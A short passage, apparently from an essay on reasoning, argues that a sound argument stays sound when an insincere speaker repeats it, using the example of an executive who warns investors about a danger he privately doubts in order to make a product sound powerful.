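An insincere speaker can also repeat a sound argument. Suppose an executive privately thinks the danger is negligible but warns investors about it to make the company's product sound powerful. If the executive borrows the argument from a researcher who believes it, the argument is as good as when the researcher made it.
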